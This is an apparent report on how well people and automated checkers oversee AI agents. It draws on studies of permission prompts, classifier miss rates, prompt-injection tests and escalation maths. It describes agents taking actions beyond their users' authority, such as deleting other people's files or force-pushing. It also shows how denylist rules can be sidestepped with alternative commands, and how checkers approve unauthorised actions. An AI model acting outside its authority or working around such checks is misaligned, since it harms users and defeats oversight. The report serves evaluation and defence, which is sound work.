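Permission prompts often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions, and reading the prompt more slowly wouldn't reveal them. These reports can't show how often review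 fails, because people seldom file a report when it works.

Reviewers can also miss errors when they are given more information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. Participants missed small but consequential errors in a long, detailed display. The researchers then designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that tested only speed and user satisfaction would have judged the new display a success.

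Reviewers can also work hard on the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

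At the kitchenware retailer, a supervisor might open the customer's photo, confirm that the jug is cracked and approve the refund. If the customer copied the photo from someone else's claim, only a search of earlier claims would reveal it. A record of the supervisor's activity would show a diligent review, even though that review could not have caught the fraud.

### When people and AI do better together

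A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and combinations of the two. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, well before coding agents became common. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, the combinations did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

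The result depended on who was better at the task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, and will sometimes overrule it when it is right. A bird expert can more easily recognise the AI's mistakes and accept its help elsewhere. On average, combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

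The type of task also mattered. Combinations of humans and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions and did better on creating content, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the studies covered creation. Approving a refund or a command is a decision, so the loss of accuracy is the more relevant result.

These experiments are old by AI standards, and the overall result was less settled than it first appeared. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses an automated system to add new experiments as they appear, supports the original conclusion. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval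 0.18 to 0.52). If scores followed a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

An employee working with AI will probably make better decisions than one working without it, but adding a person who is less accurate than the AI could make decisions worse than letting the AI decide alone. Few companies have measured the accuracy of both their employees and the AI on their own cases, so they may not know whether human review would improve their decisions.

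### A tool that helped people review court cases

Some designs do make reviewers better. In Los Angeles debt collection cases, court attorneys check up to 30,000 requests a year for *default judgments*, which are decisions in the claimant's favour because the other side did not respond. The attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

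*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, the defects were serious enough that the court should have refused, and another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had such serious defects. Trained people had reviewed these cases but had too little time to do it reliably.

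The researchers built an AI tool that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. It finds relevant passages in the file, checks that they appear there, and then writes a recommendation that cites them. The reviewer, who still makes the decision, can open the cited page and see the passage highlighted.

To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The next table shows the share of cases judged correctly.

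| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last payment was recent enough to sue | 78 percent | 87 percent | 88 percent |
| Evidence supports the amount of the debt | 86 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| Records show who has owned the debt | 88 percent | 92 percent | 93 percent |
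| The debtor agreed to the debt | 95 percent | 96 percent | 98 percent |
| The file includes a valid sworn declaration | 97 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent |
| The request matches the original complaint | 90 percent | 93 percent | 91 percent |

The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. Students could confirm a date on a highlighted line in seconds instead of searching a 55-page file for it. Students with the tool also did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences may be due to chance. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without the tool had judged correctly.

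For the requirement that the request match the complaint, the students caught 17 of 18 defective cases, up from 11. Their accuracy rose by only one point because they also rejected a few more valid cases. A court that cares more about wrongful judgments than about delays would welcome that tradeoff.

The students had more time and less experience than court staff, and they had a checklist that the court does not normally use. No group received recommendations without citations, so the study shows that the whole tool helped, but not how much the citations contributed. Still, like the Swedish mammography trial, it provides randomised evidence that reviewers can do better with AI support.

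### Combining separate diagnoses

Collecting human and AI judgments separately and then combining them can keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with more than 2,100 written medical cases with known correct diagnoses. The researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models.

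In simulations comparing groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups, the mixed groups were the most accurate. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 percent of the human diagnosticians. Adding just one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the results. This was because people and AI made different mistakes, and when the AI models failed, a person often knew the right diagnosis.

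By contrast, Anthropic's testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. The medical professionals had relevant expertise and were trying to solve each case, whereas the testers were clicking through prompts while doing something else. Neither study shows that people always add a lot, or always add little, to an AI system.

The diagnosis study used written cases rather than patients and formed its groups on a computer, so it didn't test whether clinicians could work this way. Separate judgments are also expensive, because a person has to do the full task instead of reviewing an answer. A company could reasonably pay for that on a large insurance claim, but not on a $60 refund.

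### Cigna's bulk denials

In a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that the company's physician reviewers used claims-processing software called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). The plaintiffs argue that California law required Cigna to examine the claims individually.

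Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

The plaintiffs first sued in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue but found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge allowed them to revise that claim. He also rejected some claims as too late and held that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

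By late August 2026, the California court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the physicians' reviews were meaningful. Two named plaintiffs remained after a third withdrew that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' class-action arguments and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

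The allegations therefore don't prove that Cigna's reviewers missed errors, and a physician's name on a denial wouldn't settle the dispute either.

### Conditions under which review works

The evidence supports several conditions for effective review, but researchers have tested only some of them directly.

| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can quickly verify a recommendation against its source | Tested, as part of a complete tool | The randomised court study |
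| Reviewers are better than the AI at the task | Tested, by comparing different experiments | The 2024 meta-analysis |
| People and AI judge separately before someone combines their answers | Tested in simulated groups | The diagnosis study |
| Prompts explain an action's effects in plain language | Inferred | Yan's results and the reports of file problems |
| Reviewers face few routine requests | Inferred | The decline during long sessions in Anthropic's study |
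| Reviewers have enough time, authority and motivation | Inferred | The court audit and theories of oversight |

Showing reviewers fewer approval prompts probably helps only if the remaining prompts give them a reason to look closely and enough information to decide. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but that doesn't prove that a reviewer who starts with fewer will do well. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote rules received fewer prompts and still approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw.

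Motivation depends partly on how a company organises the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers recorded participants' opinions of these strategies but did not measure how many errors each one caught.

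Faas and colleagues also cite a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. A tired overseer may lack that control, and one whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may lack the intention. The shifts, staff rotation and separation of roles that Mitchell and colleagues propose address these weaknesses, but remain untested on people who supervise agents.

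A company can test such changes itself. The larger retailer could have half its supervisors decide each refund before seeing the agent's recommendation and the other half after. It would plant known bad refunds in both queues. It would need about 300 planted refunds in each group to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent. With 3,000 refunds a day, it could finish within a few weeks. A small company would have to accept a less certain answer or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

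## How often automated checkers miss, and what they miss

A company can test an automated checker the same way it tests supervisors, by giving it known bad actions and counting how many get through. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several of these counts, and outside researchers have added more since April 2026. The miss rates range from below 1 percent to 93 percent, largely because the tests differ.

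### The developers' own figures

The figures for Claude Code's classifier come from Anthropic, and those for Codex's reviewer from Trębacz and colleagues.

| Checker | Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17 percent |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7 percent |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11 percent |
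| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12 percent, then 7 percent after changes |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7 percent |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7 percent |
| Codex, April 2026 | Whole agent runs from a hard monitoring test | 3.9 percent |

The miss rates of 17 percent for Claude Code and 9.7 percent for Codex come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show that Codex has the better checker. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. OpenAI wrote synthetic cases because its traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Synthetic cases can be easier or harder than real ones, and Claude Code's classifier missed the real actions three times as often as the synthetic data leaks. With only 52 real actions, the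 classifier's true miss rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

The tests also count different things. In the monitoring test, Codex's reviewer succeeds if it would reject at least one action in a run, so it gets several chances. Its catch rate on prompt injections falls from 99.3 to 90.2 percent when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of those extra misses weren't serious enough to block, but another company might disagree.

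Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version would have missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version would have caught. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, so part of the improvement comes from attacks Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate for ordinary work.

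False alarm rates are also hard to compare. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved, but some of the rest may have been dangerous requests that users had approved carelessly.

Even a test that uses the same attacks on both products may reveal little about their checkers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attempt 720 prompt injections against each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models with no checker, so the Claude result mostly reflects how well the agents resist attacks. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03 percent, which suggests Auto-review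 stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and Anthropic's March rates apply. The table compares the full two-stage classifier with its quick first stage alone. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones.

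| Expected result | Full classifier | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 40 | 849 |

The full classifier stops about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and lets 2 through. It also blocks 40 harmless ones, so only about one blocked action in six is dangerous. If just one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one blocked action in fifty would be. Using the first stage alone would stop one more dangerous action but raise about 800 more false alarms.

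Nobody knows how many actions are dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. If all seven denials were right and the reviewer caught 90 percent of dangerous requests, there were about eight, so ten is a reasonable figure for illustration. Ten could be too high if some denials were false alarms, or too low if agents did unreviewed damage inside the sandbox.

At the same rates, a company whose agents take a million actions a month would let through about 170 dangerous ones. Whether it can accept that depends on what those actions do, since deleting a single customer database could do far more harm than deleting 170 draft files.

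### When the checker misjudges consent

Anthropic examined the actions its classifier missed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user told an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned a force-push. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

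The kitchenware retailer could have the same problem. A supervisor who tells an agent to "sort out this customer's order" has arguably authorised a refund, but probably not the cancellation of the customer's other orders.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks whose instructions were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 37 percent of all the actions that changed something. For instance, when an agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting old files, it often edited the records directly. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and flagged 32 percent of the harmless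 ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the workload was so different.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why checkers fail by running Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks in November. The three checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions that their own agents proposed. They blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at similar rates, so there was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell the two apart.

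In one task, the agent had to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the current user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

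The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or branches the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 percent | 8 percent | 42 percent | 2 percent |
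| Codex | 92 percent | 20 to 26 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Qwen Code | 80 percent | 20 percent | 29 percent | 2 percent |

The original results therefore reflect incomplete instructions as much as poor judgment. A careful stranger reading the same request wouldn't have known the rule either. The user might have known it, so asking the user can help, provided the prompt shows whose files are at stake.

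The starting figures in the table differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers ran the checkers again. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16. A company that tests a checker only once may therefore get a figure that looks more precise than it is.

Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

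Letting the checker read the results of the agent's tools helped only when the limits were clear. In a common test across several models, the miss rate with the original requests was 58 percent without those results and 62 percent with them. With the limits stated, it was 9 percent without the results and 2 percent with them. A command to cancel job "abc123" doesn't show who owns the job, so a checker needs both the rule about ownership and the earlier output that names the owner.

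Checkers sometimes approved actions even after recognising that the user hadn't authorised them. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk. It approved 16 of them, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible.

The agents also behaved better with clear limits. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on each product with the limits included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. However, these limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A company would have to write its own, and the study didn't test incomplete or incorrect ones.

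Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, also found that precise rules help. He tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. When each rule was just a one-sentence definition, one of the models, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3 percent of the violations. Its false alarm rate was 2.5 percent per rule, but it checked every action against 23 rules, so it interrupted 30.6 percent of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the catch rate to 98.2 percent and cut interruptions to 4.8 percent of harmless actions.

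Those results may be somewhat too favourable. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses such rules. AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, and one of the labelling models also wrote the examples that worked best. That model wrote the examples without seeing the test cases, but it used the same rulebook that the labels followed. Jev 1.14 also improved on 16 new scenarios, where its catch rate rose from 84.6 to 95.6 percent.

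### Harm that the command doesn't show

A checker, like a person reading a permission prompt, can approve a harmful command because the harmful instructions are in the program the command runs. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but the command is defined in a project file called a Makefile, which could be written to delete the source code instead.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network disabled, and gives a report of the effects to a model-based checker. If the checker approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

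The researchers compared Caper with other systems on SABER, a set of 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
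| No checker | 19.7 percent | 71.6 percent | Not applicable |
| CARE, which uses fixed rules and a model for unclear cases | 15.0 percent | 69.6 percent | 2.0 percent |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety model | 18.6 percent | 62.7 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 percent | 62.7 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Caper | 6.7 percent | 7.8 percent | 1.0 percent |

These are rates of harm, not miss rates, because an agent sometimes avoids the harm without a checker's help. Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a Chinese model as its agent, so customers might see different results. But when the researchers kept both models and replaced only the approval step inside Claude Code with Caper, harm on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent, mostly because the approval step then had information about what the command did.

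Asking the checker to predict the effects from the files was less useful. It reduced harm to 3.9 percent, but the checker then blocked 62 percent of the safe twins.

Caper can rehearse only actions that stay inside the isolated workspace, so the retailer couldn't try out a payment or an email and then undo it. A malicious program might also detect the rehearsal and do its damage later, which neither set of tasks tested. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

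### Fixed rules

Arguments can't change the result of a fixed rule, but the rule covers only what its author anticipated. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) analyses denylists, or lists of forbidden commands. It gives the example of a rule that blocks "cat" (a command that displays a file) for any file with ".env" in its name, since such files often hold passwords. The rule stops "cat project.env", but an agent could display the same file with "less" or a short Python program.

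Rules that list what is allowed are safer than rules that list what is forbidden, because they block anything their author forgot, but they also raise more false alarms. The retailer's rule that refunds can go only to the original card will stop every payment to another account, including the occasional legitimate one to a customer whose card has expired.

Fixed code works best for questions with definite answers, such as who may give an order. *SudoBench* (2026) tested agents on pairs of authorised and unauthorised requests. Models with no information about authority carried out most of the unauthorised ones. When the researchers moved the decision into ordinary code that already had the right answers, the code blocked every unauthorised action. But the agents handled both requests correctly in only 63 percent of the pairs, because the code couldn't make an agent carry out a legitimate request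 properly. A real company's code would also make mistakes wherever its records of who may do what were wrong.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 percent) than in auto mode (2.4 percent). This appears to show that auto mode prevents harm outside the laboratory. A grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm was more common with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

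Users may have chosen manual mode for riskier work, and the flagging itself could also create a gap between the modes. In the hypothetical example below, both modes are equally safe, but the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
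| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3 percent | 2.4 percent |

This could happen if the safety systems also flagged dangerous attempts that the classifier had already blocked. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode would be safer than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or why its systems flagged them, so the comparison is inconclusive. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

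The grading may also be biased toward auto mode. The grading model had to judge whether the user had requested an action, and Anthropic's classifier most often goes wrong on this same question of consent. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will tend to accept the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. That would make auto mode, but not manual approval, look safer than it is.

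*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that some agents began to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask for clarification, and that human and model graders disagreed about whether this was safe. In one case, a grader recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal.

Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other. It could count harm in all their sessions, or in a random sample, and have people who don't know the mode grade some of those sessions. The current comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study of testers, in which the checker and the testers judged the same commands.

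### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

A capable checker can also miss errors because it doesn't check the source. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model review financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the original accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Lijo told the reviewer that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an error reaching the client would take up 10 hours.

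In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30 percent) contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts and missed 9 of the 12 that had an error, so 22.5 percent of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer's decision to skip a full check was reasonable given the 3 percent error rate it had been told. A full check took 27 minutes, while a 3 percent chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of 18 minutes. At the true error rate of 30 percent, the expected loss was 180 minutes. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from checking too little rather than from poor judgment. Telling it to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped, and 7 of the 12 errors still got through.

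A company could make this mistake without realizing it. If the retailer tells its checker that the refund agent is right 97 percent of the time, and an update then makes the agent worse, the checker may keep skipping the checks that would reveal the decline. Requiring the checker to run certain lookups for every case, such as searching earlier claims for the same photo, would prevent it from skipping them.

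The experiment was small and used one reviewer model, whose instructions stated the costs. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had hoped to test natural errors too, but the drafting model made none in 140 briefs.

### When the agent and its checker make the same mistakes

A second model adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, each product's agent and checker came from the same developer, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap was also greater among more accurate models, so better models won't necessarily make more independent checkers.

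*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured this overlap in a system where two AI agents assessed the same 82,332 cases. Each was wrong about 19 to 20 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8 percent of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4 percent. The two agents had agreed in about 91 percent of the cases that the system rated as less serious than they were, so a company that sent only disagreements to a person would have missed most of these dangerous errors.

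The same overlap would greatly weaken a pair of checkers. Suppose each checker misses 17 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 3 percent would get past both. But in that study, the second agent was wrong in about 70 percent of the cases where the first was wrong. At that rate, about 12 percent would get past both.

Using models from different developers should help, but only partly. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model failed together far more often than chance would predict. Mixing models removed the errors peculiar to one model, but some cases were hard for all of them. Checking for contradictions between models also misses errors that several models make consistently, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, their answers don't contradict each other.

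None of these studies measured how often a coding agent and its checker make the same mistakes. The two have different instructions and often different information, which may make their errors less alike. The results on vague requests also suggest that shared mistakes can have a simpler cause, which is that both models lack the same information. If nobody has told either model whose files are off limits, using a checker from another developer won't supply that information. Fixed rules and rehearsed commands can help because they give the checker something that didn't come from the agent's own judgment.

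### Who checks the checker

Gartner says vendors' guardian agents need supervision too. It advises companies to monitor these agents in real time and keep timestamped logs that nobody can alter, according to the trade publication IT Brew. Investigators can use the logs to reconstruct a failure, but only after someone has noticed it.

People often review what an automated checker flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes AI companies that use one model to read records of what their internal agents did, and people then investigate anything suspicious. This review can correct false alarms. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, a human reviewer rejected all 31 of an automated checker's initial findings. But reviewers who see only flagged cases learn nothing about the ones the checker missed.

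Reviewing a random sample of approved actions is a slow way to find those misses. In the earlier example, the classifier approved about 9,952 actions, two of them dangerous. A random sample of 500 approved actions would have only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the two.

Planting known dangerous actions is more efficient. With 500 planted actions and a measured miss rate of 17 percent, the true rate for actions of that kind would probably lie between 14 and 20 percent, a much narrower range than Anthropic's 52 actions give. To measure false alarms, the company should mix in harmless actions that look similar, as Wu and colleagues did with their safe twins. It should also withhold some test cases from whoever adjusts the checker, as Apollo did, and repeat the test after each update.

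Planted cases are still limited to what their writers think to include. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of an AI code reviewer. The tests contain only faults that people had already found, so they can't establish whether the tool's other findings are correct. Outsiders may think of cases that a developer's staff overlook. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring of its agents. Some of the gaps have since been fixed.

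## How many cases to send to a person

A company that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can work out which cases are worth their time. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that an action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- r, the reviewer's catch rate
- c, the cost of one review

If an action has probability p of being wrong and a wrong action loses the company L, the expected loss without review is p × L. A review costs c and prevents a fraction r of that loss, so its net value is p × r × L − c. The company should escalate the action when this value is positive, that is, when p is greater than c ÷ (r × L).

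Suppose an agent is about to change a customer database, a mistake would cost $10,000 and a review costs $5. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors, review saves money when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 9,000, or 0.056 percent, which is about one action in 1,800. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the error rate must be above 5 ÷ 1,360, or 0.37 percent, which is about one action in 270.

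Even a weak reviewer can therefore be worth paying when mistakes are expensive. If 1 percent of these actions were wrong, the weaker reviewer would prevent an expected loss of $13.60 per action for $5. But an expected loss of $86.40 per action would remain, compared with $10 if the stronger reviewer checked them.

If an automated checker runs first, r should cover only the errors the checker missed. Anthropic's testers stopped about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that got past its checker, and that rate would raise the break-even point to about 1 percent. Fewer of the remaining actions would reach that point, because the checker would already have removed most of the dangerous ones.

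For the kitchenware retailer, a two-minute review might cost $1. If supervisors catch 70 percent of wrong $60 refunds, reviewing a wrong refund saves $42 on average, so reviews break even when 1 ÷ 42, or 2.4 percent, of the requests reviewed are wrong. In the earlier example, 2 percent of all requests were wrong, so reviewing every refund would cost slightly more than it saved. About 25 percent of the requests that the checker flagged were wrong. If the retailer would otherwise have paid the flagged requests, each review of one is worth about $9.

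### Counting the good actions that reviewers block

Reviewers also block some good actions, which wastes the company's time or loses it customers. If f is the reviewer's false alarm rate and B is the cost of blocking a good action, a review is worth p × r × L − (1 − p) × f × B − c. The break-even value of p becomes (c + f × B) ÷ (r × L + f × B).

In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked about 6 percent of the necessary ones. If the database reviewers blocked necessary changes at the same rate, and each mistake cost $200, the break-even point would more than triple.

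The company could also block an action without asking anyone. Asking a person is better than automatic blocking only if the good actions that the reviewer rescues are worth more than the review and the wrong actions that slip through. That is true when p is below ((1 − f) × B − c) ÷ ((1 − f) × B + (1 − r) × L). The database example therefore has two cutoffs:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Allow without review | Send to a person | Block without review |
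|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | Below 0.19 percent | 0.19 to 15 percent | Above 15 percent |
| 13.6 percent | Below 1.2 percent | 1.2 to 2.1 percent | Above 2.1 percent |

A weak reviewer is useful only for a narrow band of cases, because above that band the company can't trust the reviewer to stop what is wrong. Online platforms use a similar pair of cutoffs. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) describes systems that estimate how harmful a post is, then use one fixed threshold to remove it and another to send it to a moderator.

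### From rejection rules to learning to defer

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces research on machines that decline difficult cases to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In the standard rejection rule, an error costs 1, declining a case costs a fixed amount c, and the machine decides a case only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the break-even rule for a reviewer who makes no errors. In the database example, a review costs 0.0005 times as much as an error, so the agent would need to be at least 99.95 percent confident to act alone.

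Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how likely the person is to judge the same case correctly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a system makes the fewest errors if it passes a case to a person whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. For example, a refund agent might be 80 percent sure that a photo shows real damage. If supervisors judge 95 percent of such photos correctly, the agent should pass the case to them. If they judge only 70 percent correctly, it should decide the case itself.

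The system has to learn from people's past decisions which cases they handle well. Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases that people find hard. They give the example of a simple model that must classify two groups, the first of which the expert classifies perfectly. A model fitted to both groups may do badly on each, but it can do well on the second if the first is left to the expert.

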